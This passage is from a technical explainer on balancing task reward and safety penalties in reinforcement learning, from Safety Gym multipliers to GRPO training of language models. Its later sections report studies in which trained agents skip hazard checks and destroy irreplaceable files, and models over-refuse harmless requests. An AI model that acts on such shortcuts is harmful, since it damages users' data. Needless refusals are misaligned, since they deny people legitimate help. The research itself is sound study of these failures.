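In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons to prefer a budget to a fixed penalty. First, a designer can't calculate and verify before training which penalty will meet a safety requirement. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent within the requirement during training. Lagrange multipliers address the first problem better than the second, because training with them also approaches the budget only gradually.

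Ray and colleagues also built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing algorithms. In the 18 tasks with safety costs, a simple point-like robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which the robot does anything unsafe adds 1 to the cost. The experiments set a limit of 25 per episode.

The researchers tested two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and TRPO, with and without a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update and looks for a small change to the policy that should meet the budget. In theory, CPO nearly satisfies the constraint throughout training. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO without a safety term scores 1.

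| Method | Task reward | Cost above budget | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The agents with multipliers came close to the budget but lost most of the task reward. CPO kept more of the reward but stayed far over the budget, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. The four-legged robot lost the largest share of its reward. It could learn to walk well with PPO and no multiplier, but with a multiplier it earned at most 5% of that reward.

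Massiani and colleagues offer practical support for penalties by citing what appears to be this same benchmark, in which penalty methods beat CPO on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues used penalty multipliers that changed during training and didn't test a fixed penalty. The results therefore show that an adjustable penalty can limit unsafe behavior better than CPO, but not whether a well-chosen fixed penalty would do as well.

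### Why the weight overshoots

The multiplier responds slowly because it is a running total of past violations. Suppose an agent's cost falls from 45 to 35 to 25, with a budget of 25. The total is highest when the cost reaches the budget, so training keeps pushing the agent to be more careful. The total starts to fall only once the cost is below the budget. By the time it has fallen far enough for the agent to earn reward freely again, it may be too low to prevent the next round of violations.

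Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this using a result from 1988. Let x be the parameters of the policy, f the negative of the task reward, and g the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. In continuous time, training follows two equations:

x′ = −∇f − λ∇g  λ′ = ηg

The first moves the policy towards more reward and less cost, and the second accumulates violations. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives

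x″ + Ax′ + ηg∇g = 0

where A depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the policy towards the budget, and Ax′ acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy swings past the budget and back again.

Engineers have long faced the same problem in machines that hold a temperature or a speed steady, and often solve it with a *PID controller* (for proportional, integral and derivative). Stooke and colleagues apply one to the safety weight:

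λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × running total + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The three K's are settings. With K_P and K_D at zero, only the running total is left, which is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term responds to the violation happening now and disappears as soon as the violation does. With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0, the example continues like this:

| Cost | Excess | Running total | Weight from the total alone | Weight with the proportional term |
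|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 35 | 10 | 30 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 | −10 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction. The derivative term increases the penalty weight whenever the cost is rising, even if it rises only from 10 to 20 with a budget of 25, so it can act before the agent breaks the limit.

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks when they used the ordinary multiplier. A larger step size removed the oscillation but reduced the task reward, because the weight jumped between extremes. In the four tasks they studied closely, adding a proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of step sizes.

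They also made some changes that help with large weights in general. They divided the whole training objective by 1 + λ so that a high weight doesn't cause huge changes to the network. They used separate networks to estimate reward and cost, so the weight can change quickly without changing what either network has to predict. Finally, they rescaled the influence of reward and cost on each update so that the two are equal when λ is 1. Without this rescaling, if all rewards are multiplied by 10, the best weight and all the controller's settings must also be 10 times larger. Agents trained with the rescaling on one task learned nearly the same way whether the researchers multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

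### Automatic weights against the best fixed one

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from the original benchmark. On four navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, they trained agents ten times with each of 25 fixed weights and identified the weight at which the cost just met the budget. They then trained agents with an ordinary multiplier.

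The best fixed weight differed between tasks, and larger weights quickly reduced the reward. On two tasks, the multiplier ended with about the same reward and cost as the best fixed weight. On the other two it did better, though training on one hadn't fully settled. One training run with a multiplier can replace a sweep of fixed weights, which took 250 runs per task in this study.

Spoor and colleagues attribute the advantage to the order of learning. An agent with a multiplier learns the task first, while the weight is still low, and then becomes careful, whereas an agent with a fixed weight is cautious from the start. This fits the earlier evidence that a strong penalty can stop an agent from practising, but it also means that an agent with a multiplier commits more violations early in training.

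They also found that the trade-off between reward and cost was almost a straight line in these tasks. That may explain why the weight had to be so precise, since a small change in it then moves the agent to one end of the line.

The study's results were less favourable to PID control. The table compares the ordinary multiplier with a controller with a proportional term but no derivative term. "Over budget" is the share of training steps, after the agent first reached the budget, in which cost exceeded it.

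| Task | Best reward, ordinary | Over budget, ordinary | Best reward, PID | Over budget, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 | 44.7% | 47.8 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8 | 47.3% | Never reached the budget | – |
| Button | 5.2 | 24.4% | 4.2 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0 | 20.8% | 3.6 | 2.2% |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning, but they tried only one group of settings. Its integral gain, K_I, was 0.0001, while the ordinary multiplier had a step size of 0.035. By the paper's formulas, if an agent exceeded the budget by 30 for 500 consecutive updates, the PID weight would reach only about 1.5. The ordinary multiplier would pass that after two updates. PID control may therefore have failed on the Goal task only because the weight rose too slowly.

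Researchers were still working on the oscillation in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It treats the ordinary and PID multipliers as special cases of this method, which was tested only in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines the multiplier with a penalty on the squared violation, and reports that its agents met their budgets on every task tested.

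Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* that an agent can meet a budget on average cost and still behave dangerously in situations it rarely encounters. A steadier weight doesn't prevent this. Their method applies the limit to every situation the agent can reach and reduces the influence of the task reward wherever a network predicts high risk. Combined with an existing safety method, it reduced collisions by 33% for a simulated walking robot and at least halved violations in a driving simulator. It still requires a weight for each type of risk.

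### Penalising only the excess

With a budget, there is also a kind of fixed weight that doesn't need precise tuning. An *exact penalty* applies only to the part of the cost that exceeds the budget. For the delivery robot, the score becomes

R − κ × max(0, f − 0.001)

where κ is a fixed weight. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, state the general theorem. If κ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one.

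For the delivery robot, the optimal multiplier is 192. With κ = 1,000, always taking the short route scores 9.9 − 9 = 0.9, and always taking the long route scores 7.9992. Taking the short route one time in 11 is exactly on budget, so it incurs no penalty and gets the highest possible score, 8.172. An ordinary penalty could never single out this policy. Raising κ to a million leaves the same policy optimal, whereas an ordinary penalty of a million would keep the robot at home.

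The theorem needs a small correction, because κ must be strictly above the optimal multiplier. When κ is exactly 192, the short route scores 9.9 − 1.728 = 8.172, which ties with the right policy even though the robot fails at ten times the allowed rate.

Classical penalty methods use the square of the excess instead. As in the earlier speed limit example, no finite weight fully enforces the limit, so people usually solve the problem repeatedly with ever larger weights. Massiani and colleagues note that very large weights make these problems hard to solve numerically, and that *augmented Lagrangian* methods avoid this by combining a multiplier with a moderate squared penalty.

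A practical drawback of the exact penalty is that it depends on the whole policy's failure rate, so the robot can't simply receive it as a reward when it crashes. The program has to estimate the expected cost and compare that with the budget.

Zhang and colleagues tested an exact penalty with κ = 5 on two simulated driving tasks. One car had to drive fast without exceeding a speed limit, and the other had to navigate dense traffic without colliding or leaving the road. They compared the penalty with an ordinary multiplier and with a network that produces a separate multiplier for each state.

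| Method | Speed task: reward | Speed task: cost per episode | Traffic task: success | Traffic task: cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier | 566 | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Multiplier for each state | 632 | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Exact penalty | 685 | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |

The exact penalty did best on the speed task and about as well as the alternatives in traffic. No method reached the goal of zero cost, but the exact penalty came close on the speed task, where an agent with no safety term broke the limit on almost all of an episode's 500 steps. Results with the exact penalty barely changed once κ was large enough, while the multipliers were sensitive to their step size. Zhang and colleagues still recommend searching over values of κ, because nobody knows the optimal multiplier in advance. But the designer only has to find a value that is high enough, as long as errors in the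 estimated cost stay small compared with the differences in reward.

### Learning the penalty from value estimates

Nangue Tasse and colleagues do without a budget. They want a penalty that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible whatever the task reward, and they call the smallest such penalty the *Minmax penalty*. We have already used their formula for deterministic problems. The general version gives a penalty of

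max( −r_min, (r_max − r_min) × D / C )

D is the longest average time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. C, the *controllability*, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, we find the state where this chance differs most and record the difference. C is the smallest of these differences.

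In the four-state example, where the agent loses less reward by failing than by reaching the goal, C was 1 and the penalty was 2. If each move goes wrong with probability p, a wrong move from the start takes the agent to the other state, and one from the middle state leaves it where it is. C is then 1 − 2p for p below one half, and the formula gives a penalty of 4 for p = 0.25 and 20 for p = 0.45. The penalty grows with p because the agent's choice has less effect on whether it fails.

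The formula applies the exchange-rate rule to the worst case, dividing the largest possible difference in task reward by the smallest difference in risk. If we treat each delivery as a single move worth between 0 and 10, the two routes differ in risk by 0.0099, and the formula gives a penalty of about 1,010. That is more than the 192 the robot needs, but it does lead the robot to take the long route. If the robot can also stay home, the smallest difference in risk is 0.0001, the penalty becomes 100,000, and the robot stays home. The Minmax penalty thus enforces the safety-first ordering even when that means the robot makes no deliveries.

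Taken literally, the definition of C covers all pairs of policies, so any two equally safe policies make C zero and the penalty infinite. The paper nevertheless gives deterministic problems a C of 1, which makes sense if we compare only policies that differ in safety.

According to Nangue Tasse and colleagues' theorem, any penalty above the formula's value makes the optimal policy as safe as possible for every task reward, and any penalty below that value makes the policy unsafe for every task reward. The first claim holds if the range of rewards includes zero, but it can be false otherwise. If the agent could lose between 1 and 2 points on every move in the deterministic four-state example, the formula would again give 2, but the agent might lose 4 points on its way to the goal and would do better by failing.

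The second part is wrong, because any positive penalty is enough on the dry version of our grid and for the satellite that earns a reward only at its target distance. In the paper's own calculations for the four-state example with p close to one half, a penalty of 1/C was enough, although the formula gives twice that. The Minmax penalty is therefore a safe upper limit for a designer who doesn't know the task reward, but it is often much larger than necessary for one who does.

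Calculating C and D would require knowing what every policy does, so the learning algorithm uses a substitute. It keeps track of the lowest and highest rewards and value estimates it has seen, all starting from zero. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with a penalty of

max( −r_min, V_max − V_min )

In one experiment, a robot crossed a grid with lava, losing 0.1 points per move and gaining 1 at the goal. After the first move, when the robot had the most to learn, the penalty was 0.1. Once the robot had found the goal, the penalty rose to roughly 1.1. Each later fall into the lava lowered the estimates for nearby squares, which could lower V_min and raise the penalty further.

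The researchers trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. They compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a version where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When random actions became more frequent, the learned penalty grew, and the robot fell into the lava more often because it started next to it.

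However, the rule sets no limit on the penalty, and an unviable state can make it fall forever. Suppose every move from some square leads into the lava. Each visit moves the square's value towards the penalty, but the penalty is always V_max below the lowest value so far. With V_max at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each visit eventually lowers both the square's value and the penalty by another 0.1. An agent that keeps exploring the square will slowly drive the penalty towards negative infinity.

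Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method on a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared ordinary TRPO, TRPO with a multiplier, CPO, and TRPO with the learned penalty, with ten runs of each. The first three earned high rewards over short episodes that often ended in a collision. TRPO with the learned penalty failed much less often but earned a lower reward. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the failure rates.

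The comparison probably makes multipliers look worse than they are. With a budget of zero, the weight can only rise, but an episode that ends at the first collision has a cost of at most 1, compared with a hundred or more for some episodes in Ray and colleagues' original tasks. A step size suited to those larger costs could leave the weight far too low here.

### What the designer still has to specify

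With a multiplier, the designer chooses a budget instead of a penalty. Safety Gym's budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 is convenient for comparing algorithms, but people running a factory would want a reason for their own budget, and none of the algorithms here provides one. The Minmax penalty needs no budget only because it is always set to minimize risk.

The result also depends on the cost function. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, knocking a vase and hitting a moving object each cost 1 per step. The program added these costs, so an agent could use up its budget on the worst kind of accident. Separate budgets with separate multipliers would prevent this, but the designer would have to set each budget. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' method treats all unsafe states as equally bad. They suggest giving lesser accidents a fraction of the Minmax penalty, but the designer would have to choose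 the fractions.

An agent isn't penalized for anything missing from the list of unsafe states. One of the simpler Safety Gym tasks includes a vase that the robot may hit without penalty, so no multiplier will discourage the robot from hitting it. Some critics of constrained learning argue that mistakes in the cost function can make an agent unsafe just as mistakes in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that programs could learn cost functions from human judgments, as they already do with rewards. They also expect a rule against hitting people to carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward for assembling one particular product, but they didn't test either idea.

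## How are safety and task rewards combined in training language models?

Developers train language models with the same methods they use for robots. The model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, or piece of text. An episode is one answer, or a whole task in which the model uses tools such as a file system. At the end of the episode, a grader scores the result. The grader may be a program that checks the answer, a *reward model* trained on human judgments, or another language model that follows written rules. A policy-gradient method then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers.

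Graders often score helpfulness and safety separately. These scores correspond to the task reward and the safety penalty, and the developer has to combine them into a single number.

### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose a user asks about fireworks, and a full answer could also help someone build a bomb. The table shows four possible answers with invented scores for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), where 1 is best.

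| Answer | h | s | Sum, weight 0.2 | Sum, weight 1 | Threshold at 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Partial instructions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The weighted sum is h − w(1 − s), where h is helpfulness, s is the safety score and w is the safety weight. The partial instructions score best when w is 0.2, and the overview scores best when w is 1. The threshold rule bases the reward only on helpfulness if s is at least 0.5, and otherwise gives a reward of −(1 − s). The partial instructions score best under this rule because differences in safety above the threshold don't affect the reward. The overview scores best under the product, h × s.

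The remaining method uses a Lagrange multiplier as the weight in the sum. If the budget allows an average harm (1 − s) of 0.1, the weight settles near 0.5, where the partial instructions and the overview score equally. The model then has to give the partial instructions a quarter of the time. Josef Dai and colleagues applied this method to chatbots in 2023 in Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

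### A weighted sum for therapy chatbots

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted sum to train a small language model as a therapist for simulated patients. A larger language model graded each finished conversation on nine therapy skills. The program then subtracted a penalty for each of four safety failures, such as giving medical advice or not responding to signs of a crisis.

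The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, and chose 0.1 because the two larger penalties destabilised training. Averaged over the four kinds of failure, the untrained model's violation rate was 0.38. Training with the 0.1 penalty lowered it to 0.13, while training without a penalty raised it to 0.43. The model trained without the penalty failed to deal with a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 10% for the model trained with it. The penalty did not lower the average skill score, which was 0.59 with it and 0.53 without.

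Huang and colleagues attribute the instability to large penalties, which they say often made the total reward negative early in training and restricted exploration. But their algorithm subtracts a group's average reward from the reward of each conversation in the group, so a negative total makes no difference by itself. A more likely cause is that each group had only four conversations, and a large penalty outweighed the differences in skill between them.

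On a set of test conversations, the grader caught 61 of the 71 violations that experts had marked, but it also flagged 68 that they had not marked. A large penalty would often have punished harmless conversations. Clinicians put the final model's violation rate at 0.20 instead of 0.13.

In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose counselling strategies, with a safety penalty that applied only when it chose an unsafe strategy for a person at high risk. The researchers don't claim that this guarantees a safe choice, because real penalties are finite and the program sometimes explores at random. When they removed the safety reward, the share of high-risk cases that the final model missed rose from 0.31 to 0.64, but its strategies were rated slightly more effective, at 3.71 out of 5 instead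 of 3.55.

### Refusing harmless requests

A safety weight that is too large makes a model decline requests it should answer, which researchers call *over-refusal*. It follows from the exchange-rate rule. Suppose a helpful answer scores 0.9 and a refusal 0.1, and the answer has a probability q of turning out harmful, which costs w. Refusing has the higher expected reward when

w > 0.8/q

If the answer would be harmful half the time, the model refuses once the weight w exceeds 1.6. If it would be harmful one time in 20, the model refuses once w exceeds 16. With a weight of 20, the model therefore refuses 19 harmless users in the second case to stop one harmful use. That may be right for a question about viruses, but it makes little sense for a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

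Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, measured the same trade-off by adding to a model's instructions a reminder not to answer questions that violate regulations. The model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 68.9% to 84.2%, but its refusal rate for harmless requests also rose, from 5.1% to 12.7%. On the hardest set of harmless questions, refusals rose from 15% to 41%.

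Wang and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that depends on whether the request is harmful. For a harmful request, a safe response, such as a refusal, earns 1.5 points. For a harmless request that sounds sensitive, a safe response earns 0.5 points and answering the question earns another 1, so a refusal earns only a third of the maximum. The model could also look up safety rules as needed. After training, it responded safely to 99.0% of harmful requests and refused only 4.3% of harmless ones.

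So a model can become safer without refusing more requests, provided the developer can label the training requests as harmful or harmless. The size of the improvement is less certain, because training and testing used grading models from the same family.

### When an unsafe answer earns nothing

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. It fully answered a request for technical details about igniting a firework charge, but refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously.

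The new method grades the answer instead of the request. One reward model scores safety from 0 to 1, where 0 is a serious violation, 1 is full compliance, and borderline violations fall in between. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1 and counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. The final reward is the product of the two scores.

The product looks as if it needs no safety weight, but we can rewrite it as a weighted sum:

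h × s = h − h(1 − s)

When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, an answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing. A more useful answer therefore loses more if it is unsafe, which makes sense for dangerous instructions. But this rule is much milder than it sounds, because the penalty can never exceed 1 and an unsafe answer earns no less than a useless one. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, and a cautious alternative is certainly safe but has a helpfulness of 0.3. The detailed answer has the higher expected reward unless its chance of getting a safety score of 0 exceeds two-thirds.

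OpenAI tested the method by comparing a model trained with it to an otherwise similar model trained to refuse. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3 on both safety and helpfulness, though the two differ in many other ways. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

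These results support grading answers and rewarding safe alternatives, an approach that *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes as a growing line of research. They don't show that multiplying the scores is better than adding them, because OpenAI changed the training examples and the definition of helpfulness at the same time.

Multiplying scores together can also work badly. Girgis and colleagues trained a model to plan a car's path using a score that drops to zero if the car breaks any of four rules, such as leaving the road. On ordinary driving scenes, this training lowered the model's average score from 0.651 to 0.612. Training with separate limits for three of the rules raised it to 0.774, though the tests still used the multiplied score. When every plan that breaks a rule earns zero, the model can't learn which rule it broke or which violation was worse. OpenAI's graded safety scores avoid part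 of this problem.

### How normalisation cancels the size of a penalty

All these methods produce a reward, but the model may never feel its size. Many developers train with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes G answers to the same request, and the program gives each one an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The group average replaces the value network that other methods need, which saves computation. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

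Suppose G − 1 answers earn the same reward r, and one violates a safety rule and earns r − P. The group average is r − P/G. The violating answer is P(G − 1)/G below it, and each of the others is P/G above it. The standard deviation is

√( [ (P(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(P/G)² ] / G ) = P√(G − 1)/G

Dividing the two distances by this gives

violation: −√(G − 1)  each other answer: 1/√(G − 1)

The penalty P cancels out of the normalised advantages. In a group of 8 with one violation, the violation gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38, whether the penalty is 1 or a billion. If the penalty is infinite, the group average is −∞ and all eight advantages become NaN. Like reward clipping, normalisation discards the information a designer conveys by making a penalty large.

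It also magnifies small differences. Suppose an agent has to delete some old files. Checking first whether anyone still needs them takes effort and reduces its reward from 1 to 0.8. If it deletes them without checking, it earns 1 when all goes well, but 8% of the time it destroys something important and earns −1,000. On average, checking earns 0.8 and deleting without checking loses about 79.

Suppose each group has 32 attempts, and the agent checks in half of them and deletes directly in the other half. In 26% of groups, no accident happens. The rewards then differ only by 0.2, which normalisation turns into an advantage of −1 for every check and +1 for every direct deletion. In another 37% of groups, one accident happens, and the other 31 attempts all get an advantage of about +0.18, whether or not the agent checked. Averaged over all possible groups, the advantage is −0.09 for checking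 and +0.09 for deleting directly.

Training will therefore make checking less common, even though checking earns about 80 points more per attempt. Raising the penalty to a million does not change this outcome, but the outcome depends on how common accidents are. At a risk of 10%, training favors checking and not checking almost equally.

### Agents that skip the check

In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested larger penalties on language models in situations like this. They built 1,295 simulated office tasks in which every request is harmless but a hidden hazard may make the obvious action disastrous. In one task, the agent has to delete three outdated price tables. If the hazard is present, another program still uses the tables every night, and they contain 1,126 values that exist nowhere else. The agent can check for the hazard with the right tool, but each check reduces its reward.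 On average, the hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes.

The researchers trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on 918 of the tasks, and tested them on the other 377. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| None, with an instruction to be careful | 85.5% | 80.0% | 70.5% |
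| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| GRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Ordinary GRPO made every model more dangerous, and multiplying the penalties by 8 helped only slightly. The multiplier did little better than ordinary GRPO.

TAP, short for tail-aware post-training, gives more weight to the worst outcomes in each group. It starts from the normalised GRPO advantage z and calculates

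wᵢ = e^(−2zᵢ) / (sum of e^(−2z) over the group)  new advantage = 1 − G × wᵢ

In the group of 8 with one violation, the violation's advantage falls from −2.65 to −6.87, and that of each of the other seven rises from 0.38 to 0.98. In the file example, the average advantage of checking rises from −0.09 to +0.48, so the agent learns to check.

TAP lowered the harm rate of all three models without making them much worse at their tasks, and they completed at least 94% of tasks when there was no hazard. On a second benchmark, in which some actions needed permission, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of hazardous episodes before training, 86.3% after GRPO and none after TAP. But on the office tasks, all three models still caused harm in most hazardous episodes after TAP. For OLMo-3-7B, telling the untrained model to be careful worked slightly better than TAP.

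### Is averaging to blame, or normalisation?

Dong and colleagues argue that an agent that maximises average reward takes risks its user would reject, because users dislike rare disasters more than an average suggests. In their example, an accident deducts 1.5 points and happens 10% of the time, while a check deducts 0.3 points. The average loss from accidents is 0.15 points, so such an agent skips the check. With the degree of risk aversion used in TAP, the user would give up as much as 0.53 points to avoid the accident, and so would prefer the check.

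However, a larger penalty leads to the same choice. If the accident subtracts 5.3 points instead of 1.5, it lowers the average reward by 0.53, and an agent that maximises average reward will also give up as much as 0.53 points for a check. A designer can therefore still express how much the user minds a disaster when rewards are averaged, as long as the penalty keeps its size during training. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that with raw rewards a larger penalty could make checking the better choice.

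The design of their tasks makes it possible to estimate when this would happen. They kept a task only if acting directly beat the best safe method by 0.03 to 0.30 points on average. GRPO's preference for the shortcut was therefore the correct response to the original rewards. In a typical task, a disaster cost 0.70 points and the hazard was present 8% of the time. If acting directly always causes a disaster when the hazard is present, multiplying the penalty by 8 raises its average cost by

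7 × 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.39

This is more than the shortcut's largest permitted lead, so on a typical task checking should have earned the higher average reward once the penalty was eight times larger. The trained models still caused harm about 95% of the time. Normalisation explains this continued harm better than averaging does. Training also lasted only 40 steps, so the models may not have had time to learn a better policy.

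A clearer test would train the same models with the larger penalty but without dividing by the standard deviation, which Dong and colleagues don't report doing. When they applied TAP's weighting to raw rewards, harm rates were 71.9%, 90.8% and 99.6%, all higher than with normalisation. They attribute this to a model's attempts becoming more alike as it learns, which shrinks the differences in raw reward and so reduces the extra weight on bad outcomes.

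TAP itself keeps the normalisation, so it doesn't need a precise penalty either. In the file example, a check gets −0.96 if the group contains no accident and about +1 if it contains any. The agent's caution therefore depends on how often a group of 32 includes an accident. Smaller groups include one less often, so by this calculation a developer who reduces the group size to save money also makes the agent less cautious.

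### Normalising each reward separately

The simplest fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, but this can cause a different failure. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried it on a model learning to use tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for the right output format. The model learned to make better calls but never used the right format, while a model trained with ordinary GRPO used it 76% of the time.

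Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately and then add the results. The developer's weights then act on the normalised scores, so the division can't cancel them. This raised the share of correctly formatted answers to 81%. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that even rare safety violations get a large advantage under this method, because the program compares them only with other safety scores.

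In the file example, we can treat effort and accidents as separate rewards. A check always gets −1 for effort. For safety, it gets an average of +0.17 times the safety weight, since it never causes an accident. Checking therefore becomes more common once the safety weight is about six times the weight on effort. The designer can again use the weight to influence how often the model checks, but the weight no longer represents how many points of effort it is worth spending to avoid an accident. It would still have to be about six if the penalty for checking were 0.002 points instead of 0.2, because normalisation makes any consistent difference in effort equally important.

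Girgis and colleagues apply the same idea to Lagrange multipliers. If the program adds the rewards first and then normalises, the multiplier on each cost is in effect rescaled by

(standard deviation of that cost) / (standard deviation of the total)

Raising one multiplier changes the total's standard deviation, and so changes the influence of every other reward. In a small grid with lava, agents trained this way became too cautious and hardly used a budget that allowed violations 1% of the time. With separate normalisation, their violation rate moved closer to that limit. In the driving test, separate normalisation raised the score from 0.743 to 0.774 on ordinary scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on harder ones. The car stayed on the road in 93% of ordinary scenes, short of the 99% target.

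Dong and colleagues cite this method as the source of the multiplier that barely helped in their tests. This is some evidence against normalisation being the only cause. But a multiplier has to grow before it has any effect, and 40 training steps may have been too few for it to reach a value like the six in the file example.

Even when rewards are normalised separately, weighting them may not produce the priority that a developer intends. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in fewer than 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to do that first. Halving the weight on length made almost no difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. This raised accuracy on a hard competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers that were too long also rose, from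 0.2% to 12.3%.

A developer could use the same rule for safety by giving the helpfulness reward only to answers that pass a safety check. Helpfulness is often easier to learn than safety, and with this rule the model can't earn the helpfulness reward by ignoring safety. Liu and colleagues didn't test the rule on safety, where a model can easily pass the check by refusing everything.
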